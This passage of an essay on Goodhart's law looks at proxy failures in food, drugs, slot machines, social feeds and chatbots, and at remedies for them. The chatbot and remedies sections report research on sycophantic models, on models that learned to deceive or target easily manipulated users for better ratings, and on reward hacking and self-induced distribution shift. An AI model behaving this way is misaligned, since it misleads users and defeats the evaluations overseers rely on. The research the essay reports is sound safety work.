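Most of the excess disappeared when the ultra-processed food had an ordinary energy density. The remaining 170 kcal and the 200 kcal difference between the two rich diets could both be due to chance.

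The researchers nearly halved the energy density but cut the share of hyper-palatable food only from 74% to 56%, so the results don't show that energy density matters three times as much as taste. They also had no diet that was hyper-palatable and low in energy density, so the trial can't show whether the two factors strengthen each other. More than half the calories in the minimally processed diet also came from hyper-palatable food, so an ordinary kitchen can produce these combinations.

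Eating speed has its own effect on how much people eat. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) compared two diets in 41 healthy adults. Both diets were almost entirely ultra-processed and were matched for energy density, portion size and how much people liked the food, but one had textures that take longer to eat. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slower diet. It also contained less fat, but the researchers found that this did not explain the result. A company with a reason to do so could therefore sell ultra-processed food that people eat less of.

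Dicken and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, moved the comparison into people's homes. 55 adults in England with a high body weight received ultra-processed or minimally processed food for eight weeks at a time. Both diets followed national advice on healthy eating. Nestle (2025), a nutrition researcher, writes in a commentary on the trial that participants got about 4,000 kcal a day and ate as much of it as they wanted. They lost 1% of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2% on the minimally processed diet.

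So unlimited ultra-processed food doesn't always make people gain weight, at least when it meets healthy-eating guidelines. These participants rated the flavour of the minimally processed food lower, so taste may have contributed to the difference. A diet that works on a ward can also be hard to keep to at home. Ten of the 12 people who withdrew did so while on the minimally processed diet, and none while on the ultra-processed one.

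The evidence that processing itself causes overeating is weaker. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) matched two diets for energy density and added sugar as well as the usual nutrients, held calories constant for two weeks, and then offered people aged 18 to 25 a buffet. Overall, they ate about the same amount after either diet, although those aged 18 to 21 ate more after the ultra-processed one. In *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, Dolan (2026) reports on a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a closely matched meal of other foods. Something other than the listed nutrients caused that difference, but a larger rise in insulin after one meal doesn't show that people eat more.

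### What food companies search for

Companies do search systematically for what people like. In 2013 the journalist Michael Moss described how the market researcher Howard Moskowitz developed a new flavour of Dr Pepper by preparing 61 versions and running nearly 4,000 tastings. Moskowitz was looking for the "bliss point", the amount of sugar at which people like a drink most. This qualifies Elizabeth's claim that people want sugar without limit, because past that point they like the drink less, just as gull chicks pecked less at a rod that was too thick. A company looking for the best-liked drink therefore stops adding sugar at the bliss point.

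Between 1988 and 2001, tobacco companies owned several large American food brands. Fazzino and colleagues found in 2023 that, during those years, these brands' products were 80% more likely than others to combine carbohydrate and salt at hyper-palatable levels. By 2018, such products were common whether or not a tobacco company had owned the brand. This is consistent with companies copying what sells, but it does not show that anyone intended to make people overeat.

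Companies also adapt when customers or governments object to an ingredient. When Americans tried to avoid fat in the 1990s, Nabisco sold them fat-free cookies with plenty of sugar, and these kept people eating. When the UK began taxing sugary soft drinks in 2018, many manufacturers cut the sugar to stay below the tax threshold, often adding sweeteners, and the new drinks had fewer calories. The companies were protecting sales in both cases, and whether customers benefited depended on what buyers wanted or the law required.

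A company can exploit people's appetites without knowing why its products sell, just as an orchid exploits wasps without understanding them. If it keeps whichever products sell most, it may end up with soft, rich food that people finish before they feel full. But customers also want food that is cheap, convenient and slow to spoil, and supplying that is not exploitation. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026), written after a lawsuit over "hyper-palatable" products, argues for moving the debate to food's metabolic effects. To establish exploitation, a court would still need to know how much more people eat because of a company's design choices.

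### How much weight does each explanation deserve?

The three tests set out earlier give different results for overeating. Appetite still works fairly well on ordinary food, since people with unlimited unprocessed meals did not gain weight over two weeks. That counts against a changed environment as the main cause, but it isn't decisive, because two weeks is a short time and supermarket fruit differs from wild fruit.

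The test for harm at high values is positive for energy density but not for sweetness. Even so, 2 kcal per gram is not extreme for a single food, since honey has about 3 and nuts about 6. A whole diet this energy-dense that also takes little effort to get or chew is unusual. Brunstrom and colleagues cite a proposal that people evolved to prefer foods with a high "energy-to-satiety ratio", which provide more calories before people feel full. This preference would have been useful when calories were scarce. If the proposal is right, this ratio is the proxy that modern food pushes too far, and Garrabrant's extremal reading is correct about the type of failure, though sugar is a poor example.

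Overeating meets the test for an adversary, because companies clearly profit from it and adapt their products. But the test doesn't show how much people would still overeat if they cooked equally rich and soft food for themselves.

It is reasonable to attribute about 50% of this overeating to extreme values, 35% to exploitation and 15% to a changed environment. These figures are judgements, and no exact division exists because the causes multiply one another. Extreme values get the most weight because changing the energy density or texture of food in experiments has changed how much people eat. Exploitation comes next because it explains why such food is so common and heavily sold, but no trial has measured its separate effect. The changed environment, constant availability, is necessary for overeating but gets the least weight because it did not produce overeating on its own on the ward.

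The feeding trials behind these weights are small and short. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* puts them at roughly 10 to 55 people and two days to eight weeks. Three kinds of result would change the division:

- **Longer trials of unprocessed food.** If people with unlimited unprocessed food regained the weight over a year, the changed environment would deserve much more.
- **Commercial food against home-made copies.** If people ate far more of a best-selling product than of a home-made version with the same richness, texture and mix of fat, sugar and salt, exploitation would gain at the expense of extreme values. If they ate the same amount, the companies' part would be limited to making such food cheap, common and well advertised.
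- **The full results of the four-diet trial.** BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* lists it as completed in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled. If the difference between the two rich diets grew and the effect of energy density shrank, combinations of fat, sugar and salt would become the likelier cause. That would leave more room for companies that design food around taste.

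## Which failures explain drugs, gambling, engagement feeds and flattering chatbots?

A rich cake at least contains the energy its taste indicates, but cocaine contains almost nothing the body can use, and some people still come to want it more than food.

### Drugs

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes addiction as a proxy failure inside the brain. The proxy is dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain estimate what is worth time, energy and attention. In the paper, the goal can be either fitness or wellbeing, and here it means wellbeing.

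Dopamine has more to do with wanting than with pleasure. When a reward is better than expected, the brain releases a burst of dopamine that strengthens the connections that led to the reward, so the person is more likely to repeat what they did. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, whether or not anything good has happened. The brain then overvalues the drug and whatever the person associates with it. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and finds other activities less worthwhile.

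In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish expressed this idea as a model of learning. Suppose V is the value the brain expects from an action and r is the reward that follows. After each experience, V changes by a fraction α of the difference

δ = r − V

If a meal has r = 1, V rises towards 1 and levels off as δ shrinks to zero. In a simplified version of Redish's model, a drug adds an amount D to δ that no expectation can cancel, so δ never falls below D. With D = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each dose raises V by at least 0.05, so twenty doses raise it by at least 1, however high it already is.

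One prediction of Redish's model was wrong. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that comes on with the tone, because the food is no surprise. In the model, cocaine is always a surprise, so rats should learn about the light when the reward is cocaine. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found in 2007 that the rats learned little about it, just as with food. Drugs may still distort learning through dopamine, but probably not by making every dose a surprise.

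Drug use fits causal Goodhart best. The user raises the dopamine signal without producing the benefits that usually go with it, like a teacher who alters grades. Without drugs, activities that produce a strong signal, such as eating when hungry or seeing a friend, are mostly worth repeating. The proxy still works for these ordinary activities, which counts against a changed environment as the main cause. The signal doesn't have to be extreme, since even a modest burst misleads if nothing good has happened.

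Purifying a drug makes it a more extreme stimulus. Coca leaves are usually less than 1% cocaine, and people in the Andes have chewed them for thousands of years, whereas smoked cocaine reaches the brain within seconds and in a much larger dose. Sellers also act as adversaries. In 2007 the company behind the opioid OxyContin pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, gives more weight to sellers and to the changed environment, arguing that companies engineer and market products to exploit a learning system that evolved where resources were scarce. The paper is a short commentary and doesn't measure how much addiction the marketing causes.

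Direct access to the proxy also can't explain who becomes addicted. In an American survey from the early 1990s, about a third of people who had ever smoked had become dependent on tobacco, compared with about a sixth of those who had tried cocaine.

#### Has anything failed if the user wants the drug?

In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addiction can be rational. John and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that people who take drugs show that they prefer to take them, so by definition their drug use can't be a failure. The theory predicts that users who look ahead will cut down when they expect prices to rise, and a study of smoking found that smokers do. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers who plan ahead and then fail to keep to their plans would respond the same way.

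Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, accepts part of the objection. Addiction and ordinary choice use the same reward system, so a strong reward doesn't prove that a drug has hijacked anyone. Ainslie would call it a hijacker only if the preference for it is temporary. One way this can happen is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over later ones, for example as

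present value = A / (1 + days of delay)

Suppose a night of heavy drinking has A = 6 and feeling well the next day has A = 10. Ten days beforehand, the drinking is worth 0.55 and feeling well is worth 0.83, so the person plans to stay sober. On the evening itself, the drinking is worth 6 and feeling well is worth 5, so the person drinks.

Cigarette taxes are one way to check this. A tax can only burden people with a settled preference for smoking, but it may help those who keep failing to stop. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2005 that people who were likely to smoke became happier when taxes rose, in both the United States and Canada, so the preference does seem temporary for many smokers. Someone who never wishes to stop would not meet Ainslie's test, even if smoking shortened their life.

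The evolutionary history of drugs raises a different problem, because nicotine and cocaine are poisons that protect plants from the animals that eat them. In a field experiment published in 2004, wild tobacco plants altered to make very little nicotine lost about three times as much leaf as normal plants. Unlike an orchid, which benefits from attracting wasps, a plant whose leaves were rewarding to eat would lose more of them. In 2008 Roger Sullivan, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein called this conflict between the poisons' function and their rewarding effect the paradox of drug reward. They also doubted that such chemicals are new to humans, because we have enzymes that break them down.

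One proposed answer is that people evolved to seek small doses of nicotine because it kills intestinal worms. Among Aka foragers in central Africa, men with more nicotine in their bodies had fewer worms, though this is only a correlation. If the idea is right, a liking for nicotine was once useful, and cigarettes are a mismatch made worse by large, frequent doses. The idea would apply less easily to alcohol, which does not protect plants from pests as nicotine does.

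### Gambling machines

Slot machine players judge how they are doing partly by cues that normally accompany a win, such as flashing symbols and a jingle. Those cues are the proxy, and the goal is to win money, or at least to know what the fun costs. Manufacturers design the cues, and casinos have a strong incentive to keep the machines that earn the most. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reports that slot machines bring in about 63% of casino revenue in Nevada.

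#### Losses that look like wins

Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. Someone who bets 90 cents across nine lines may win 40 cents on one of them, and the machine plays the sounds and flashes the lights of a win although the player has lost 50 cents. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Betting on more lines on a slot machine makes payouts more frequent but doesn't increase the share of the money bet that the player gets back. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* describes a simulation of 5,000 spins on a real slot game. The machine paid out on 15.4% of spins with one line and on 47.9% with 20. At one credit per line, the player got back about 90.5% of the money bet in both cases but lost 20 times as much with 20 lines.

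Players respond to these payouts much as they do to small wins. Graydon, Stange and Dixon (2018), in *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, describe an earlier experiment in which a two-credit payout was either a real win on a one-line game or a net loss of 18 credits on a 20-line game. Players tend to pause after a reward, and they paused equally long after both payouts, and longer than after losing the whole bet.

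In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013), 96 gamblers played 200 spins with winning sounds and 200 without. Each set had 28 real wins and 28 disguised losses. When asked how often they had won more than they bet, players guessed 33 times on average without sound and 36 with it. Most of those who had a preference chose the version with sound. Players who counted every disguised loss as a win would have guessed 56, so the error was moderate.

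Disguised losses may also affect which machine people choose. Graydon and colleagues gave 33 students a choice of four games. Two paid back 115% of the money bet over 100 spins, and two paid back 85%. One game at each payback rate had disguised losses.

| Game chosen for further play | With disguised losses | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pays back 115% | 58% | 24% |
| Pays back 85% | 15% | 3% |

Most players still found a profitable game, so the celebrations did not hide the results completely. The comparison is also imperfect, because the games without disguised losses had larger real wins to keep the payback equal.

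The effect depends on the cue, which a designer can change. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, found that players treated disguised losses more like ordinary losses when a negative sound followed them. Britain's Gambling Commission (2021) announced a permanent ban on online slots that celebrate losses as wins. SBC News' *Loose slot standards lands Betfred operator a £240k penalty* (2025) reports that the company behind Betfred had to pay £240,000, partly because some of its games still celebrated losses as wins.

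#### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. In basketball, a near miss is useful feedback because the player can adjust the next throw slightly. Each spin of a slot machine is random, so a near miss gives no information about the next spin. Barton and colleagues cite manufacturers' design documents showing that some machines produce near misses far more often than chance would.

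Their review covers 51 studies, most of them on near misses. Near misses raised skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 10 of 11 studies. The effects on behaviour were less consistent. Three studies found that people played longer, and three found no change in the number of bets.

In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) found no effect of near misses on continued play in pigeons or people. They also identified a flaw in a well-known experiment that had found the opposite. In its first stage, a near miss came before every win, and a win followed 9 of the 12 near misses. Players therefore had a good reason to continue after a near miss, which they would not have on a real machine.

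Palmer et al. (2023) found clearer effects in preregistered online experiments, where researchers commit to their analysis in advance. After a near miss, people started the next spin sooner and bet more than after an ordinary loss. A preregistered scratch-card replication, listed in FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, found that near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards people bought. Near misses therefore seem to affect how people feel and how they place the next bet, but the evidence that they keep people playing longer is weaker.

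Gambling machines are the clearest adversarial case among the human examples. The casino keeps what the player loses, and the misleading cues are within the ordinary range: a disguised loss pays back less than the bet but sounds like a small win. The evidence is stronger for disguised losses than for near misses. Neither feature explains why people gamble at all, and people also bet on lotteries and dice.

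### Engagement feeds

Two proxies can fail together on a social media feed. Users rely on their urge to read the next post to judge whether it is worth reading, while the platform uses clicks and viewing time to estimate what users value and therefore whether they will keep coming back. The ranking algorithm does most of the optimising, but people who post also learn what attracts attention.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what people click on with what they say they want. They collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets, mixed together, without being told which set each came from.

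Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the newest political ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter had found in internal tests that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm, so the company's measure improved while users got political tweets they wanted less. 404 Media (2026) reports a newer study of the site, now called X, which again found that the feed prioritized engagement.

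The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own ratings. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by dropping tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore also an imperfect proxy if the goal includes understanding political opponents.

Sometimes an engagement measure serves neither the user nor the company. From 2017, Facebook's algorithm counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that when Facebook later cut the weight to zero, people saw less misinformation and violence and were just as active as before. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a similar result. A feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly reduced toxic content, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before.

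#### How much of the time do people regret?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) report an experiment that comes close to Ainslie's test. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their phone use. Their policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction* (2026), sets out the results.

Some participants could set daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. 89% used the feature without being paid to, and average social media use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks. People would have no reason to pay for limits on their later choices if they expected to agree with those choices.

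Other participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. Using less for a while made it easier to use less later, so six weeks after the payments ended they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on social media than the control group.

From these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Cutting down had modest benefits. Concentration improved, but happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The estimated loss to Americans is about $20 billion a year, whereas estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

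The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became so common. Researchers guided participants through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment didn't change the feeds, and some of the 48 minutes may be time people would have wasted on any convenient app, including the web browsers the study counted.

In March 2026 Meta and Google lost a landmark American case over deliberately addictive design. The companies profit from time that many users would rather not spend, which supports an explanation based on adversarial exploitation. The algorithm also picks a few posts from a huge supply, so selection is very strong, but none of these studies varied its strength to see where users' ratings peak. Exploitation combined with strong selection is the best explanation for perhaps a third of use. For the rest, engagement may be a fairly good proxy for what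 people want.

### Chatbots that flatter

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which is a proxy for accurate, useful answers. Users rely on a similar proxy when they take a chatbot's agreement as a sign that they are right. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but its test scores were good and the users who tried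 it seemed to like it.

Flattery can win approval without extreme optimisation. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a correct one. Stronger training can make this worse, as in the reward-model experiments where the score kept rising after quality had peaked.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic chatbots affect users in a study they released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. In separate experiments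 in 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme, and that they tended to see the chatbot as unbiased.

A study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, which Anthropic released in January 2026, suggests that regret reveals only some of the harm. Users rated conversations higher than usual when the chatbot risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Ratings fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted on its moral judgements or its scripts for what to do, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false. Ainslie's test would miss this last group, because someone who never discovers the mistake has no reason to change their preference.

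#### Can training exploit people when nobody intends it?

A flattering chatbot can exploit its users even though OpenAI doesn't appear to have wanted one, just as orchids exploit wasps without intending to. Training on approval favours any answer that users approve of, including answers they approve of because they can't see what is wrong with them.

In work published in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models only on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When just 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise them and treat them badly while behaving well with everyone else. A general liking for agreeable language would not explain this difference, because the model's behaviour depended on who would reward it.

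Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a milder version with real people in 2024. After ordinary training on human feedback, a model became better at convincing evaluators with limited time that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before.

So training on approval can exploit users without anyone intending it. The training process fits the role of adversary better than the finished model does, because the model stops adapting to its users when training ends, whereas orchids keep evolving. Developers also gain when people use a chatbot more, so their interests only partly match the user's. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days. But when it replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model that August, many users protested, and it restored the old one for paying customers. Some of the protesters may have missed its warmth more than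 its flattery, and a company can't tell which they missed just by counting complaints.

### The human cases compared

The table puts these verdicts beside those for contraception and processed food. The percentages for food are rough judgements.

| Case | Proxy and goal | Changed environment | Extreme values | Another agent | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Sexual desire, for fitness | Main cause | No | No | Changed environment; often no failure for wellbeing |
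| Processed food | Calories before fullness, for health | Necessary, about 15% | Main cause, about 50% | About 35% | Extremal, with exploitation |
| Drugs | Dopamine, for wellbeing | Small part | Purified doses | Sellers | Causal |
| Gambling machines | Signs of winning, for money | Small part | Small part | Main cause | Adversarial |
| Engagement feeds | The urge to read on, for time well spent | Small part | Large part, but untested | Large part | Adversarial, with strong selection |
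| Flattering chatbots | Approval, for good answers | Small part | Grows with harder training | Training itself, without intent | Misspecified reward that leads to exploitation |
| Pornography | Sexual images, for a real partner and fitness | Probably large | Plausible | Sellers compete for attention | Uncertain |

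## Are these three failures or one, and do they need different remedies?

Most of the human cases involve more than one failure, so the three may not be as separate as their names suggest. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, fearing bubonic plague, paid residents for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats were soon running through the city, and some people had begun to breed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the population surged. John and colleagues open with this story and argue that addiction, grade inflation and reward hacking in AI have the same underlying cause.

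### The case for one phenomenon

In this account, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to have minds. The regulator may be a government, a market or a population of peahens, and the agents may be people, peacocks or patterns of brain activity that compete to control behaviour.

A proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when it has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some actions affect the proxy and the goal differently. When Hanoi paid for rat tails, killing a rat earned money and served the goal, while breeding one earned money and harmed the goal. Sealing the sewers might have reduced the number of rats, but it paid nothing. The payments therefore drew effort away from sewers and towards breeding.

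The argument also covers changed environments. Evolution or a designer can fit a proxy to only a limited number of environments, but the possible future ones are unlimited, so even random change will tend to break the proxy's link with the goal. Optimisation makes a break more likely because it steers towards environments where the link fails. Rat farms, for example, would have been very unlikely to appear in Hanoi by chance.

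This explains why proxy failures are so common. But John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the claim about complexity, and they have no formal model of the shared mechanism. They also stress that pressure doesn't always lead to failure. For example, a company may go bankrupt if its sales department inflates its figures, so managers have a reason to check them.

### When a learner causes the shift

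Some machine-learning researchers also treat two of the failures as one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model that is accurate on a chatbot's old answers may not be accurate on its new ones. On this view, overoptimisation is a distribution shift that the chatbot's own training creates.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a remedy based on this idea. The researchers retrained the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to the existing comparisons that best represented the chatbot's current answers. This method performed significantly better than standard ones on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Correcting for distribution shift therefore reduced the harm from overoptimisation, which is good evidence that the two are closely related.

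Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied endogenous shifts, which the learner itself causes. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

In one of their experiments, a program repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, and its penalty was the total squared error. Whenever it guessed above 0.5 for the second number, the first number was zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average penalty of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number lowers the average to about 1.25, because this adds about 0.25 to each round's penalty but removes an average of 1 from the next round's.

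Ordinary training reacted only to the error in the current round, so the program didn't learn to manipulate the numbers. The researchers then trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. This process compared results over many rounds, and it could produce programs that did manipulate the numbers, although the measure of success was the same. In a simulated news service, it also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

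These results support a link between optimisation and distribution shift, but they also show why the cause of a shift matters. A designer can change a training method that rewards manipulation, but can't use training to prevent a shift caused by an outside event such as a drought.

### Disputes about what counts as failure

One of the 20 commentaries published with John and colleagues' article rejected two of their biological examples. The article had given peacocks' tails as a possible proxy failure, because peahens' preference for large tails can persist even when the tails don't indicate health. The commentator replied that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have many descendants. If other peahens also like large tails, a son with a large tail will attract more mates, so the proxy still works.

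The other example was newborn marsupials, which have to race to their mother's teat. Strong forelimbs help a newborn win but don't make it the healthiest offspring. The commentator objected that the winners later become parents, which should limit how much they sacrifice to win.

John and colleagues accept the argument about peahens for that goal. But they point out that a population without the fashion for large tails would waste less energy, so the same preference can help an individual's descendants but harm the population. They are less persuaded about the marsupials, because a newborn that loses the race never becomes a parent.

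Another commentator wanted a more general theory that would describe everything as control systems, without human terms such as "goal" and "agent". On this view, addiction is a failure for the person but a success for the dopamine system. John and colleagues answer that a control system's target state is itself a goal. That seems right, since nothing can fail without some standard. But their answer also weakens the case for a single phenomenon, because almost any system with feedback will fit the description once somebody has chosen a goal for it.

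The commentaries led John and colleagues, who make the strongest case for a single phenomenon, to distinguish *closed* proxy failure, where optimisation makes the proxy worse, from *open* failure, where the proxy is poor for some outside reason. They note that the two can call for opposite responses, because relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but will tend to make a closed one worse. For example, hiring quotas in a few countries do nothing for women elsewhere, which is a reason to use quotas more widely rather than abandon them.

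But their distinction doesn't separate all three failures. The commentator Milind Watve used the term "proxy exploitation" for cases where an outsider benefits from a proxy. For example, universities judge researchers by the journals they publish in, which helps commercial publishers earn profit margins of 20–40%. John and colleagues class this as open failure, along with harmless animals that copy the warning colours of poisonous ones. A drought would also be an open failure, but it doesn't adapt to the animals it affects, whereas mimics may become more convincing over generations as predators get better at spotting them.

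### Problems with the list of types

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that some of the divisions between Garrabrant's four types are badly drawn. It calls "adversarial" too broad and suggests distinguishing agents that corrupt information from incentives that are badly designed. In one of its examples, a program learning to navigate a room lost points so often that it learned to walk out of bounds immediately, which ended the task without a penalty. The example involved no attempt to deceive, and the program's score of zero was not extreme.

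The post also objects that "adversarial" is defined by who is acting, while the other types are defined statistically, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap. Its author later largely accepted this as unavoidable. Manheim replied in the comments that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. John and colleagues similarly treat the causal and adversarial types as equivalent, because they differ only in how the proxy is raised.

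That is reasonable for describing the damage, but who raises the proxy matters when choosing a remedy. A teacher who alters grades in her own records can just stop, while a school that receives money for high grades has a reason to look for another method if one is blocked.

The post's remaining criticism is that regressional error isn't Goodhart's law, a doubt Garrabrant shared in the sugar example. This is persuasive because choosing a shorter basketball player would not help, and the remedy for ordinary measurement error is to measure better.

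Mateusz proposes a different typology, based on which belief about cause and effect was wrong:

- **Structure:** someone is wrong about what causes what. Plaques in the brain may be only a symptom of Alzheimer's disease, in which case removing them might not help patients.
- **Function:** someone is wrong about how a cause affects the result. Doctors advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, but this deprived the immune system of a chance to learn which foods were safe.
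- **Randomness:** someone is wrong about how likely different outcomes are, as when a planner underestimates how often very severe accidents happen.

Mateusz combines each of these with three reasons the belief was wrong, including the "transfer failures" mentioned earlier. The nine combinations help locate the mistake in a model, but they still don't distinguish a drought from a dishonest seller. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may require assumptions about an attacker that natural distribution shift does not supply.

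### Do the remedies differ?

If the three failures were the same for practical purposes, a remedy for one should work about as well on the others. The table compares three kinds of remedy and gives the main basis for each judgement.

| Remedy | Changed environment | Extreme values | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit optimisation | Little help (argument) | Helps (experiments) | Little help, and may backfire (argument and a Go experiment) |
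| Train in varied situations | Helps (experiments) | Helps if training covers the extremes (experiments) | Stops known attacks but not new ones (experiments) |
| Secrecy or active defence | No help (argument) | Secrecy doesn't help (argument); updating the proxy does (experiments) | Secrecy may help (argument); defence makes attacks harder to find (experiments) |

#### Limiting optimisation

People limit optimisation when they set a daily time limit on an app or stop looking for a slightly better deal. The best evidence that this helps with extreme values comes from reward models, where stopping optimisation near peak quality avoids the later decline. KL penalties and quantilization have a similar purpose. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such limits in image generators. Without a tie to the original model, repeated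 training concentrates increasingly on the highest-scoring images, including any that exploit errors in the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a more selective penalty that discourages answers mainly where the reward model is uncertain.

None of this restores a proxy that an outside change has broken. In the earlier food model, an eater who already had enough energy would lose less by choosing fruit at random, but either fruit would still do harm. The fearless island birds weren't selecting hard for anything, so limiting selection wouldn't have helped them.

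Limiting optimisation also does little against an adversary who needs only an ordinary proxy value. In Go it would have made things worse, since the ring attack beat KataGo more often when the program simulated fewer moves. Reducing what the adversary can gain is more promising, since a smaller bounty on rats would have attracted fewer breeders.

An organisation can find it hard to hold back when its competitors don't. John and colleagues describe how Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

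#### Varied training

Training can prepare a learner for a change in the environment by including examples of that change, as a driving school does when it takes learners onto a skid pad. Moving the coin in a few training levels did this for CoinRun agents, and minimax regret training can search for such levels automatically. The same approach works for extreme values if the training data cover them, as with the reweighted comparisons.

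An adversary looks for whatever the training left out. Adding examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training stopped the original attacker but not a newly trained one. Similarly, employees who have learned to recognise last year's scam emails may fall for this year's.

Training in varied situations can also help when a learner causes the shift. Krueger and colleagues rotated their programs through copies of the environment, much as an organisation rotates inspectors between sites, so that no program stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from manipulating it. Rotation stopped the manipulation in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service.

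#### Secrecy and active defence

Teachers use secrecy when they write a new exam each year and keep the questions hidden. The biologist David Haig suggested in his commentary that people may strive harder for excellence if they don't know how their work will be judged. But honest students then don't know what to study either. Neither secrecy nor inspection would help when a proxy fails because of a drought.

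Secrecy is also little use against overoptimisation, because a developer can't train a chatbot on scores while hiding them from the training process. Active defence is more useful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The chatbot kept apologising until training collapsed. The paper's remedy is to let the reward model adapt as the chatbot changes, so that no fixed trick keeps earning high scores. *SHIFT* (2026), which deals with video generators, also updates the reward model during training.

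These methods treat the model in training much like an opponent, whether or not it has a goal of its own. They make failures at extreme values harder to distinguish from adversarial exploitation, since in both cases something keeps searching for the proxy's weaknesses.

Against a real opponent, active defence made attacks on Go programs harder to find but didn't end them. KataGo lost a larger share of games to a new attacker after nine rounds of this defence than after training only on examples of the ring attack. The comparison is rough because the two versions faced different attackers, but it provides no evidence that the more active defence was better.

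#### Using several proxies

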